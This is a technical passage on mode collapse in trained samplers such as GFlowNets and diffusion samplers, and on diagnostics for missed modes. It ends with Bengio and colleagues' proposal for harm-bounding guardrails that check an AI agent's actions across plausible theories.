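The protein stories give a small example. The sampler starts with no arrow and can add A → B, add B → A, or stop. Set the reward of the unlinked theory to 1, so that each linked story has a reward of about e^20. Suppose training has gone wrong, and the sampler picks A → B almost always and B → A once in a billion draws, with ln Z_θ = 20. The loss is zero on every trajectory the sampler is likely to draw. The loss on the trajectory to B → A is (ln 10^(−9))², or about 429, but that trajectory is so rare that the average loss over the sampler's draws is 0.0000004. The estimate Z_θ is half of the true Z, which would reveal the problem if Z were known.

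Training a sampler on its own draws is called *on-policy* training. Whitammer and colleagues proved that the on-policy gradient of trajectory balance, with respect to the forward policy, is twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence between the forward and backward distributions over trajectories. If δ is the logarithm inside the loss, the gradient of δ² is 2δ ∇ln P_F(τ), and the gradient of reverse KL is the average of δ ∇ln P_F(τ) over the same draws, because any constant added to δ averages out. *Trajectory balance* (2022) had derived a special case with a fixed backward policy, and *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) extends the result to more general spaces, including continuous ones.

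A GFlowNet trained only on its own draws therefore has the weaknesses of a reverse-KL fit. Trajectory balance, however, also works *off-policy*, on trajectories from some other source. The exact sampler still minimizes the loss, provided that the source can produce every theory to which the target gives positive probability (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026, *f-Trajectory Balance*).

Reverse KL can also use outside trajectories, but each one must be multiplied by an importance weight, P_F(τ) divided by the probability that the outside source gives to τ. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out that the resulting gradient estimates usually have high variance. When the sampler is missing a mode, the weight also removes nearly all of the signal from trajectories that reach it. If an outside source draws each protein story half the time, the trajectory to B → A gets a weight of about 2 × 10^(−9),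 which is the correct weight for recovering an average over the sampler's own draws. Trajectory balance applies no such weight, so the loss of 429 counts in full.

### Other sources of training draws

The simplest outside source is the sampler itself with some randomness added, for example by flattening its probabilities or occasionally taking a random action. In the protein example, a 1% chance of choosing uniformly among the three actions would reach the missing story about once in 300 trajectories. But the chance shrinks with every extra unlikely choice required. If a missing theory takes ten particular choices, each one of 20 options and each given almost no probability by the policy, the same rule would reach it about once in 10^33 trajectories.

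Another source of training data is a *replay buffer*, which stores past draws and reuses those with the highest reward or the highest loss. It keeps rare finds available for training, but it can't supply a mode that no draw has reached.

*Local search* starts from a finished theory, uses the backward policy to undo some of the steps that built it, and rebuilds it with the forward policy. A Metropolis test, or a rule that accepts only improvements, then determines whether the new theory is kept. This resembles a Markov chain and has a similar limitation. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) argues that local search finds modes close to the current draws but rarely finds distant ones.

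They propose training a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, to find theories where the main sampler, the Student, has a high loss. With δ now defined as positive where the Student draws a theory too rarely, the Teacher's reward is

R_T(x) = [ε + (1 + C) δ²] × R(x)^a if δ > 0, and [ε + δ²] × R(x)^a otherwise

where ε is a small constant, C is 19, and a sets how much the Teacher also favours probable theories. Each missed theory therefore counts 20 times as much as an equally large error in the other direction. In the protein example, the bracket is about 8,600 for the missing story and only ε for the one the Student has fitted.

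Each training round takes a batch of trajectories from the Student, the Teacher or a replay buffer, computes the Student's loss on them, and uses the batch to update both networks. The Teacher's target changes as the Student improves, and once the Student is exact, the Teacher samples theories in proportion to R(x)^a.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with high-reward regions behind low-reward walls, and on two continuous targets: a mixture of 25 bell curves in two dimensions and a 32-dimensional density called Manywell. None of the methods in the table below used the target's gradient. The last two columns give forward KL, measured over whole trajectories.

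| Source of training draws | High-reward cells found, 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 grid | Forward KL, 25 bell curves | Forward KL, Manywell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only (on-policy) | 17 | 18.3 | 263 |
| Student with added noise | 24 | 15.1 | 191 |
| Replay of high-reward draws | 120 | 12.1 | 215 |
| Replay of high-loss draws | 47 | 1.8 | 46 |
| Teacher | 247 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The results on the continuous targets are impressive, but on the grid the Teacher found fewer than a fifth of the modes. The paper counts every high-reward cell as a mode, and its reward formula implies 1,296 of them. The Teacher also barely changed the distance between the Student's distribution and the target, which was 1.634 with the Teacher and 1.635 without it, in the paper's units. On an easier 256 × 256 grid, the Teacher increased the number of high-reward cells found from 734 to 2,453, out of about 2,500.

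The Teacher also improved the discovery of high-reward molecules, DNA sequences and RNA sequences. On the largest sequence task, which used RNA strings of length 14 (about 268 million possibilities), replaying high-loss draws worked clearly better than replaying high-reward ones. On three smaller tasks, the two were about equal. This suggests that in a large space, knowing where the sampler is wrong matters more than knowing where the reward is high.

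### Diffusion samplers and the target's gradient

A *diffusion sampler* applies the same idea to continuous theories. It starts from a fixed point or random noise and takes many small steps (100 in Kim and colleagues' experiments). Each step adds Gaussian noise and a shift computed by a network. Trajectory balance still applies, with densities replacing probabilities and a fixed noising process replacing the backward policy. The original diffusion samplers minimise reverse KL over whole paths.

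Many diffusion samplers also build the target's gradient into the network, in the form

push(x, t) = N_1(x, t) + N_2(t) × ∇ln p(x)

where N_1 starts near zero and N_2 starts at one. At the beginning of training, such a sampler behaves much like a Langevin chain. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *No Trick, No Treat*, tested what happens without the gradient term. Their target was a standard mixture of 40 bell curves in two dimensions, and they replaced the network with a larger one that received only the position and time. The table gives the evidence upper bound (EUBO), which equals ln Z plus forward KL, for one sampler trained with three losses. Here ln Z is zero, so a perfect sampler would score zero.

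| Training loss | With the gradient | Without the gradient | Without it, from a near-correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.49 | 28.5 | 3.03 |
| Log-variance | 0.77 | 16.3 | 0.44 |
| Trajectory balance | 1.36 | 23.0 | 0.45 |

The untrained samplers already produced draws in all 40 modes, and training then removed modes, as it did in the variational fits that began with a wide density. The failure was therefore not one of exploration. Giving the network the value of ln p(x) in place of the gradient did not help. For the last column, He and colleagues first trained a sampler with the gradient, copied its behaviour into a network that doesn't use the gradient, and continued training. Trajectory balance and the log-variance loss then kept the modes, while reverse KL started to lose them again.

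One loss penalises violations of the differential equation that the sampler's density should satisfy. He and colleagues tested it on a path whose intermediate densities they built from the target's own bell curves, so the path already contained the locations of the modes. On this path, the loss seemed not to need the gradient during its training simulations, as its error, by a different measure, was 0.0034 with the gradient and 0.0040 without it. With the ordinary geometric path and the same starting density, the error was about 7 in both cases.

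Normalizing flows can collapse, as diffusion samplers can. Xu trained flows by reverse KL on a 16-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, and they reached only two of the eight and missed between 78% and 87% of the mass.

He et al. then asked whether training with the gradient was worth the computation. They ran parallel tempering on the 40-mode target and fitted a diffusion model to its samples. Almost all the neural samplers needed several orders of magnitude more target evaluations than this two-step method. The gap may be smaller on other targets, because a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture is easy for parallel tempering. The result still weakens the case for training without target samples, since the most successful versions appear to get much of their mode coverage from a Markov chain built into the network.

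Kim and colleagues obtained good coverage on their continuous targets without using the gradient, so it isn't strictly necessary. But a sampler does seem to need some information beyond its own draws and their rewards, either from the gradient or from a second source of trajectories. This matters for discrete theories such as causal graphs and computer programs, which have no gradient.

### Training in stages

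Guo and colleagues address collapse by changing the target gradually. On their 24-by-24 lattice of spins, an earlier training method quickly settled on mostly-up or mostly-down grids, then reinforced that pattern by training on its own draws. That earlier method weights each trajectory by how probable it is under the target relative to the sampler, and early in training a few trajectories have enormous weights.

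Their *proximal* method adds a penalty for moving too far from the sampler of the previous stage, (1/η) times the reverse KL divergence from it. The solution of each stage is a compromise between the previous sampler and the target, and its effect is to raise every trajectory weight to the power η/(η + 1). With η = 0.1, a trajectory that would have weighed 10^12 times as much as a typical one weighs only 12 times as much. If the method solves every stage exactly, the distribution after stage k is proportional to

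p(x)^(1 − λ_k) × ν(x)^(λ_k), where λ_k = 1 / [(1 + η_1)(1 + η_2) ... (1 + η_k)]

and ν is the starting distribution. With η = 1 throughout, λ halves at each stage and falls below 1% after seven.

This is a learned form of annealing. For discrete theories ν is uniform, so the intermediate targets are exactly the tempered densities p^β with β = 1 − λ_k. The method should therefore have the same difficulty with narrow modes as tempering. The two modes of Guo and colleagues' lattice are mirror images, so it does not test this.

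On continuous targets, they compared samplers by *Sinkhorn distance*, roughly the cost of moving one set of draws onto another. In 50 dimensions, the results were:

| Sampler | 40 bell curves | Heavy-tailed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal sampler | 328 | 353 |
| Best earlier neural sampler | 496 | 395 |
| Denoising diffusion sampler | 5,435 | 2,155 |
| Path integral sampler | 10,406 | 2,113 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 46,370 | 3,297 |

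The proximal sampler also did slightly better than the best rival on a system of 55 interacting particles (165 coordinates). Removing the proximal term brought mode collapse back. Sinkhorn distance combines errors in position, shape and weight, so these figures show a large improvement overall but don't measure how much posterior mass each sampler still missed.

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt at a common comparison. It lists 17 methods, gives full results for 12, and covers 12 kinds of target with up to 1,600 dimensions. It introduced the evidence upper bound (EUBO) as a test for mode collapse, which Kim and colleagues and He and colleagues later adopted. The EUBO requires exact draws from the target, and the benchmark has these for only five of its targets. Coverage could not be measured directly for the other seven, which include regressions on medical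 and credit data. Later comparisons, such as Guo and colleagues' on seven continuous targets, mostly use synthetic densities and small physical systems, where the answer is known.

### From test problems to theories and language models

GFlowNets have been applied to real theory spaces. Whitammer and colleagues cite work from 2022 that used them to sample posteriors over causal graphs. Researchers can check such a sampler against the exact posterior only when the graphs are small enough to enumerate them all. Kim and colleagues name causal discovery as a future application of their Teacher, so their coverage results do not yet extend to it.

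Language models can express far more theories than a graph sampler can. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from a reference model, with β here setting the strength of the penalty. Fawkes and Hartford show that this is the same as minimising reverse KL from the distribution

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where y is an answer and r(y) its reward. The reference model plays the part of the prior, and exp(r/β) that of the likelihood. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore reverse-KL variational inference, and it can drop correct answers just as a variational fit drops modes.

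For example, suppose the reference model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, a different correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 0.1, π* gives the two correct answers probabilities of about 75% and 25%. A model that always gives the first answer has a reverse KL of 0.29 nats from π*, which lowers the training objective by only 0.029. Being wrong 3% of the time would lower the expected reward by about as much.

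Fawkes and Hartford replace the squared loss of trajectory balance with losses that penalise missing answers more heavily. Let Δ be the log of the model's probability for an answer minus the log of its target probability. The squared loss, Δ²/2, corresponds to reverse KL, and e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1 corresponds to forward KL. If a model gives an answer a billion times too little probability, the squared loss is about 215 and the forward-KL loss is about a billion. If it gives a billion times too much, the losses are about 215 and 20. Both losses can use off-policy draws, and both are minimised when the model matches the target exactly.

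On a two-dimensional grid with four modes, a sampler trained with the forward-KL loss found the modes faster than one trained with standard trajectory balance, while one trained with a more mode-seeking loss got stuck at the first mode it reached. In a molecule-design task, a mildly mode-covering loss gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, and a mildly mode-seeking loss collapsed. Moving gradually from the mode-covering loss to the mode-seeking one during training gave varied molecules with high rewards.

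The language-model experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The training answers came from versions of the model 50 steps out of date, which made the training off-policy. Over 300 steps and three random seeds per setting, the mode-covering losses produced models with higher entropy (more varied output), with a trade-off against reward.

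If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.005, the unnormalised probabilities can reach e^200, which overflows. For this experiment, Fawkes and Hartford therefore multiply Δ by β before applying the loss, which weakens the effect. For an answer under-weighted by a factor of e^200, the forward-KL loss is then only 1.4 times the reverse-KL loss.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure here, because a model can have high entropy by phrasing one solution in many ways. The problems in these sets usually have a single correct final answer, so any useful variety would be in how the model reaches it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a mode-covering loss makes a model offer rival explanations of the same evidence. Kim and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2024) on GFlowNet training for inference in language models and suggest adding a Teacher to it. A direct test would give a language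 model problems with several known, distinct correct explanations and count how many it finds under each loss.

### Extrapolating to modes nobody has visited

The main argument for trained samplers over Markov chains is that a network can generalise. Evaluating an unnormalised density gives its height at one point but doesn't show whether there is a higher peak far away. However, a network that has found three modes equally spaced along a line can propose a point where another might be, and the sampler can evaluate the density there. A wrong proposal uses only one density evaluation, and a correct one finds a mode that a chain making small moves might never have reached.

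Trained samplers can find unsampled modes very well when the modes combine independent parts. Manywell is a product of 16 copies of a two-dimensional density with two wells, so it has 2^16 = 65,536 modes. A network that represents the 16 parts separately needs to learn only that each has two wells, and can then produce combinations that never appeared in training. A scientific example would be a set of theories that differ in several independent mechanisms.

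The comparison between the Teacher and replay of high-loss draws is the best evidence for generalisation in these experiments. Both concentrate on theories that the Student fits badly, but the buffer can only return theories that some draw has already reached, while the Teacher can propose new ones. On the hard grid, the Teacher found 247 high-reward cells and the buffer found 47. On Manywell, the forward KL was 1.1 with the Teacher and 46 with the buffer. Part of this gain may come from the Teacher drawing more varied trajectories, because the experiment doesn't separate that effect from generalisation.

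These targets also have very regular modes. On the grid the high-reward regions are symmetrical, and on Manywell every mode is a copy of the same well. An irregular posterior offers less to extrapolate from. In the two-mode example, if a network is trained only on draws near 0, nothing in its training favours proposing 10 over 7 or −30. No method of generalising could locate the hidden ball in He and Zhang's lower bound, because its position is unrelated to anything outside it.

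The Teacher can miss modes for the same reason as the Student. Its reward is high at a missed mode, but its training uses that reward only at theories that come from the Teacher, the Student or the buffer. If the Teacher's network has learned a pattern that includes the missed mode, the Teacher will probably sample it. If the missed theory depends on a concept that none of the known theories contain, the Teacher has to find it by chance, as the Student would.

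## Which checks can reveal a missed mode

No training method guarantees that a sampler finds every mode, so users need to check for missed ones. The available checks differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. Some use only the sampler's own draws, and a sampler can score perfectly on these while missing most of the posterior. Others use outside evidence, such as a target with known modes, data simulated from a known theory, or a separate search. These can reveal a missed mode, but they cannot prove that the sampler found every mode.

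### Scores computed from importance weights

The ELBO is a poor check for missed modes, for the reasons given in the section on reverse KL. In the two-mode example, an analyst comparing the fits by ELBO would pick the narrow fit, which misses a mode.

The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how even the importance weights are. Write p̃ for the unnormalised density, so that p̃ = Zp. Each of the n draws x_i from a sampler with density q gets the weight w_i = p̃(x_i) / q(x_i), and

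ESS = (Σ w_i)² / (n Σ w_i²)

ESS is 1 if all the weights are equal and 1/n if a single draw has all the weight.

Suppose a sampler matches the posterior exactly on a set S of modes with total mass ω and never leaves S. Its density there is q(x) = p(x)/ω, so every weight is

w = Z p(x) / (p(x)/ω) = Zω

The weights are all equal, so ESS = (nZω)² / (n × n(Zω)²) = 1, the highest possible value. Because ω cancels, the ESS doesn't depend on the missing mass, 1 − ω. In the two-mode example, a sampler that draws from N(10,1) has an ESS of nearly 1 even though it misses 90% of the posterior.

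ESS can stay high even when q matches the posterior's shape on S only approximately. Xu proves that if q is within a factor e^δ of that shape, ESS is at least e^(−4δ), however much mass q misses. A sampler accurate to within 5% on the modes it keeps therefore has an ESS of at least 0.82.

Xu tested effective sample size (ESS) on a 16-dimensional mixture of eight bell curves. A sampler that drew from only one of them missed 87% of the mass, yet its ESS was between 0.979 and 0.996 over repeated runs. The trained flows that missed 78% to 87% of this target still had ESS values of 0.907 to 0.965.

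ESS does fall when a sampler reaches every mode in the wrong proportions, because the weights then differ between modes. Samplers S and T from the earlier table both have a missing mass of 0.3. If they draw perfectly within each mode they reach, ESS is higher for S, which never enters mode 3 (0.84), than for T, which reaches all three modes (0.58).

For a Markov chain, the effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain's correlated ones. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Roy, 2019) gives the usual formula, which divides the number of draws by one plus twice the sum of the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart, and so on. A chain confined to one mode can still have a high effective sample size, because the correlations soon fade if it moves around that mode quickly.

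### Agreement between chains

The most popular check on Markov chains is *R-hat*, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chain means. For chains of length n,

R-hat = ((n − 1)/n × W + V) / W

which is about 1 + V/W for long chains. (Some software reports the square root.) The usual rule accepts values below 1.1, and stricter versions use 1.05 or 1.01. In the two-mode example, if three chains are near 0 and one is near 10, V is 25, W is 1 and R-hat is about 26. If all four are near 0, V is close to zero and R-hat is about 1.

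The Gelman-Rubin diagnostic compares only the chains' draws, so it can't detect a mode that no chain has entered. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) gives an example in which five chains started in the same mode of a two-mode target. The diagnostic fell below its threshold of about 1.0016 after 4,100 steps, although no chain had found the other mode. The rank-based version proposed by Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) corrects other flaws, such as failures when chains have heavy tails or unequal variances, but it has the same limitation. Moins, Arbel and colleagues, in *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022), call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

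A high R-hat can mean that the chains have settled in different modes or that they are mixing badly. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, separate these cases by computing R-hat for every pair of chains and linking the pairs that agree. Two or more linked groups suggest distinct modes, while a chain with no links may have found a mode of its own or may have failed to mix. Gu and colleagues note that chains forming a single group may have explored the whole posterior or only one mode.

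The method also needs many chains. Getting at least two chains into each of M modes takes at least 2M chains, and usually more. With eight chains and four modes that are equally easy to reach, Gu and colleagues' formula gives an average of 8 × (3/4)^7, or about one chain that is alone in its mode. In real problems, some modes are much harder to reach than others.

### Stein discrepancies

A *kernel Stein discrepancy* (KSD) compares the sampler's draws with the target density directly, without needing Z. In one dimension its square is

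KSD² = E[ (s_p(x) − s_q(x)) k(x, x′) (s_p(x′) − s_q(x′)) ]

where x and x′ are independent draws from q, s_p and s_q are the scores of p and q, and the kernel k is larger for closer points. Integration by parts removes s_q, so an analyst needs only the draws and the target's score.

KSD gives little outside evidence of a missed mode. Although the score comes from the whole posterior, its value within one mode hardly depends on the others, as the section on Markov chains explained. In the two-mode example, a sampler that draws from N(0,1) has a KSD of at most 0.0000015 if the kernel never exceeds 1. If the sampler's centre were off by 0.01, KSD would be about 0.008 with a common choice of kernel, so this small error in position raises KSD thousands of times more than missing the other mode does.

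KSD has the same trouble with proportions. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) found that when two modes are far apart, KSD needs a very large sample to detect a wrong mixing ratio. Zhang and Barber (2022) show in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* that the related *Fisher divergence*, the average squared difference between two scores, tends to zero as the modes separate, whatever their weights.

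### Comparing normalising constants

If a sampler has lost some modes, its own estimate of Z is too low. Suppose q covers a set S of modes and nothing else. The average importance weight is then

E_q[p̃/q] = ∫_S p̃ = Z × (posterior mass of S) = Z × (1 − support loss)

An analyst who has a reliable estimate of Z from another method can divide the two. The shortfall equals the support loss.

But if the sampler reaches every mode, the average weight is exactly Z, however wrong the proportions are. A mode that gets too few draws gives each of them a larger weight, and the two effects cancel. The comparison and ESS therefore respond to different errors:

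| | Missing mass | Support loss | ESS | Shortfall in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler S | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Sampler T | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

Xu confirmed this on two targets with twelve samplers that reached every mode. They put up to 64% of the posterior mass in the wrong modes, but a comparison with a sequential Monte Carlo estimate of Z gave a missing mass of 0.0000 every time. More computation would not help, because the two constants would be equal even if computed exactly.

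Support loss can also go undetected if the reference estimate is too low. In the two-mode example, if the reference has also missed the mode at 10, both it and the sampler give 0.9Z, so the shortfall is zero. In low dimensions, numerical integration can give a reliable reference. Roy describes a tool that does this and reports the share of the target that a Markov chain has not yet captured, but the tool is unusable in high dimensions.

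Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, computed their reference from draws of the target itself, using the fact that the average of q/p̃ over exact draws from p is 1/Z. Multiplying this average by the sampler's average weight gives the share of the target the sampler effectively covers. For a flow that had dropped one of two mirror-image modes in a physical system, the product was about 0.5. The target draws came from a Markov chain, so the method works only if that chain visits both modes. If the chain and the flow are both confined to the same mode, the product is 1 and the check doesn't reveal the missed mode.

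### Targets with known modes

The simplest outside evidence comes from testing the sampler on a synthetic target whose correct answer is known. Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025), in *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, recommend a mixture of two bell curves with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. They vary the dimension and the distance between the curves, and make each curve wide in the directions where the other is narrow. The score is the share of draws that land in the heavier mode, which should be about 66.7%.

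Each method was run 48 times per setting, with 8,192 draws per run. Langevin chains stayed in the mode where they started once a significant barrier separated the modes. Single-Gaussian variational fits always collapsed, and normalizing flows trained by reverse KL also collapsed except when the modes were nearly connected and the dimension was low. Sequential Monte Carlo and parallel tempering got the weights right in easier settings but did worse as the distance between modes and the dimension increased together. A diffusion-based method that estimates its scores by Monte Carlo gave the best results in high dimensions.

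In the collapsed settings, the standard deviation over the 48 runs was zero because every run had the same error. An analyst who repeated a real fit and kept getting the same result might find this reassuring. Grenioux and colleagues also tuned each method with exact draws from the target, which a real analyst would not have, so the results show each method close to its best.

*Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) also scores samplers by how well they recover a known mode weight, and gives each method the same number of density evaluations. Blessing and colleagues earlier proposed a score for how evenly the draws spread over the known modes, from 0 if they all fall in one to 1 if every mode gets an equal share. That suits only targets with equally probable modes. In the two-mode example, a perfect sampler would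 score 0.47 and one that split its draws equally would score 1. (Blessing and colleagues give a variant for unequal modes.)

A sampler that fails on simple targets, such as a mixture of two Gaussians, will probably fail on harder ones, as Grenioux and colleagues argue. Passing is weaker evidence of how it will do on those, because such a mixture has little in common with, for example, a posterior over causal graphs.

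### Simulated data

A test on simulated data can use the analyst's actual model. The analyst draws a theory H* from the prior and simulates a dataset D from it, as in forward-KL training. H* is then an exact posterior draw for D, produced without the sampler. The analyst runs the sampler on D and compares its output with H*.

*Simulation-based calibration* compares that draw, H*, with draws from the sampler. The analyst chooses a numerical summary of a theory, takes L draws from the sampler, and counts how many have a lower value than H*. If the sampler is exact, H* is one more draw from the same distribution, so the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to L. The analyst repeats this for many datasets and checks whether the counts are uniform.

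Suppose every simulated dataset gives a posterior like the two-mode example, and the sampler returns 99 draws from N(0,1) each time. For about one dataset in ten, H* is near 10 and exceeds all 99 draws. Over 200 datasets, H* would exceed all the draws about 22 times, compared with about twice for an exact sampler.

The check does not detect a sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior, because H* is also a draw from the prior and the counts will still be uniform. Using a summary that depends on the data, such as the likelihood of D under each theory, fixes this. Small modes are a more basic problem, since the check can detect a missed mode only when H* falls in it. If the missed modes hold 0.1% of each posterior, there is an 82% chance that H* never falls in one across 200 datasets.

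*Bidirectional Monte Carlo* uses the exact draw to measure the error of an annealed sampler. The average log weight is at most ln Z when annealed importance sampling runs forwards, from the hot density to the posterior, and at least ln Z when it runs backwards from H*. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the sampler's draws and the posterior.

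In a very crude version, the hot density is N(0,1), there are no intermediate levels, and the posterior is the two-mode example, where ln Z = 0. The forward run gives −0.105. The backward run also gives −0.105 if H* is near 0, but about 47.7 if H* is near 10, so its average is 4.67. The average gap of 4.78 nats reveals the missed mode, but nine out of ten simulated datasets show no gap.

A sampler that passes these tests on simulated data may still miss modes on the real data, because the tests average over datasets that the prior generates. If 99% of those datasets have one-mode posteriors and the real dataset's posterior has three modes, the sampler's average performance is weak evidence that it will find all three. The real data may also be unlike anything the simulator produces if the real process matches none of the theories.

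An analyst can make the simulated data more realistic by drawing H* from the theories the sampler found for the real data, but this may hide a missed mode. Suppose a sampler for the protein example always returns "A activates B". If the analyst simulates from the prior, half of the linked datasets come from "B activates A", and the failure is obvious. If the analyst simulates only from theories the sampler returned, every dataset comes from "A activates B", and the sampler appears to be right every time.

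### Withholding a known theory

On real data, researchers can test a sampler by withholding a theory they already know from its starting points, training data and replay buffer, then checking whether the sampler finds it. To decide whether the sampler should have found the theory, they compare the theory's unnormalised density with those of the theories the sampler returned. In the two-mode example, the modes are equally wide and the density at 10 is one ninth of the density at 0, so about a hundred of a thousand draws should fall near 10. If none do, the sampler has missed the mode.

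This test uses the real posterior, and a failure is conclusive. A success shows only that the sampler can find theories like the one withheld. Even if it finds 20 out of 20 withheld theories, it could miss up to 14% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level. Known theories are also probably easier to find than those nobody has thought of. The test can be hard to set up with a language model, because the theory may have appeared in its pretraining data.

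### A separate search for modes

Xu's preprint, which has a single author, proposes to search for modes independently of the sampler and then count how many of the sampler's draws fall in each. Detecting a missed mode takes only one point inside it and a measurement of its shape, so this should be much cheaper than sampling the posterior correctly. The check has four steps:

1. Start an optimiser from R random points spread over a broad region, and let each run climb to a peak of the density. The last stage of the climb uses second derivatives, because simpler methods often stopped at points that were not peaks. Merge the runs that reached the same peak.
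2. Estimate the mass of each peak x_j by treating it as a bell curve, m_j = p̃(x_j) × (2π)^(d/2) / √(det A_j), where A_j is minus the matrix of second derivatives of ln p̃ at the peak. Rescale the masses to add up to one, which gives estimates of the p_j.
3. Take a large number of draws from the sampler and assign each to the nearest peak, measuring distance in units of that peak's width. The shares are estimates of the q_j.
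4. Add up the shortfalls to estimate the missing mass M.

In the two-mode example, a search that starts from points between −5 and 15 finds both peaks. Their masses come out as 0.9 and 0.1. If all the sampler's draws are near 0, the estimated missing mass is 0.1, which is correct.

The check detects both support loss and weight misallocation, and it needs no draws from the posterior and no estimate of Z. It also doesn't need the sampler's density, so it works on diffusion samplers whose ESS can't be computed. Real modes are not exactly bell-shaped, but an error in the mass formula that is the same for every mode cancels in the rescaling.

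The estimate is wrong if the search misses modes. If the search finds only the mode that the sampler also found, the estimated missing mass is zero. Xu therefore compares the modes found by R starts with those found by a quarter as many, and clears a result only if the following conditions hold:

- the total mass found has grown by less than 10%;
- the number of modes found has grown by less than 10%;
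- less than 5% of the mass is in modes that only one start reached.

Xu calls these thresholds heuristic and did not calibrate them on separate problems.

The tests covered three 16-dimensional targets with known answers, four search sizes from 32 to 1,024 starts, and five random seeds, for 60 runs. The rule cleared 16 runs, and all but one of those, a small search on the Gaussian mixture, had an error below 0.01. Thirteen of the 16 used 1,024 starts, so a longer search is the practical next step when a run is not cleared.

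With 256 starts, the check took 2.7% of the computation used to train the sampler, and its average error was between 0.001 and 0.018. A carefully tuned sequential Monte Carlo estimate took 70% to 282% of the training computation and was slightly more accurate on the Gaussian mixture but less accurate on the other two targets. Parallel tempering, which estimates the mode weights directly, matched the right answer to four decimal places on one target, using about 16 times as much computation as the check.

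The check is this fast only on problems of moderate size. It took 2.7% of training time in 16 dimensions and 18.7% in 128, and Xu extrapolates that it would take as long as training at around 700 dimensions. The check also needs many starts to produce a small estimate. For a perfect sampler on the Gaussian mixture, the estimated missing mass was 0.098 with 256 starts and 0.006 with 1,024.

A cluster of 13 atoms was much harder. Its energy landscape has about 1,500 local minima, each a possible mode. Xu ran five searches of 6,000 starts, and each found the known lowest-energy arrangement but only 413 to 446 distinct minima. The mass formula also failed, because moving or rotating the whole cluster does not change its energy, so the density is flat in six directions. A standard correction from chemical physics fixed the formula.

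The incomplete search could not be fixed so easily. At high temperatures, where several minima share the probability, 500 starts captured only 3% to 4% of the mass found by the full search. The modes with the most mass were broad, shallow minima that the optimiser rarely reached. At low temperatures, the search was reliable, but a single minimum held all the probability, so there was no other mode for a sampler to miss. Xu found no temperature at which the cluster had several important modes and the search reliably found them.

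The check also does not apply to discrete theories, which have no second derivatives. These include causal graphs and computer programs, where missed explanations are a particular concern.

### Why no finite search can certify completeness

Xu also proves that no check of this kind can certify that nothing is missing. The result applies to any algorithm that evaluates an unnormalised density and its first two derivatives at N points, to finite precision. For any answer the algorithm gives, there is another density that matches the first at all N points, to within that precision, but has nearly all of its mass elsewhere. The algorithm would return the same answer for both densities, so it must be badly wrong about at least one.

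The construction adds a bell curve far from every point that the algorithm evaluated. In one dimension, suppose the original density has a total mass of 1 and the computer's precision is 10^(−16). A bell curve of mass 99 centered at least 13 units from every evaluated point changes no reading by more than the precision, yet it holds 99% of the new total mass. There is always room for it because the line is infinite.

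He and Zhang, by contrast, proved their lower bound under assumed limits on how spread out the density is and how sharply it changes. If an analyst had reliable limits like these, an exhaustive search could in principle rule out a large missed mode, but the computation required would grow exponentially with the dimension. It is hard to see how an analyst would get such limits for a posterior over scientific theories.

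Random starts, like parallel chains, can all miss a mode with a small basin of attraction. If each start reaches the mode with probability a, then R independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − a)^R, the general formula given by Xu. For a = 0.001 and R = 1,024, this is 36%. The rule for clearing results does not detect the miss, because the smaller search missed the mode too and neither count changes. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3/a starts, which is 3,000 here and three million for a mode that one start in a million reaches. Even a mode with most of the posterior mass can have a very small a.

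## Risk bounds taken over plausible theories

Even an AI system that knew the exact posterior would need a rule for deciding which actions are too dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose such rules and prove bounds on how often the rules underestimate risk. They treat harm as a yes-or-no event, and each theory τ gives a probability h(τ) that a proposed action will cause it. A *guardrail*, a program that checks each action before an agent takes it, blocks the action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Because h(τ) varies across theories, the guardrail needs a way to get one estimate from many.

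### A committee with one member who is right

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm with equal weight, the other members' lower estimates can pull the result below the correct member's. Using the highest estimate instead guarantees a result at least as high as the correct member's.

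Suppose nine members put the probability of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.1%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10% would allow the action. A guardrail that used the highest estimate would block it.

If each member is equally likely to be right, the average of 6.1% is the correct probability of harm given the evidence. But the risk under the correct theory could be ten times higher, so the average does not bound it.

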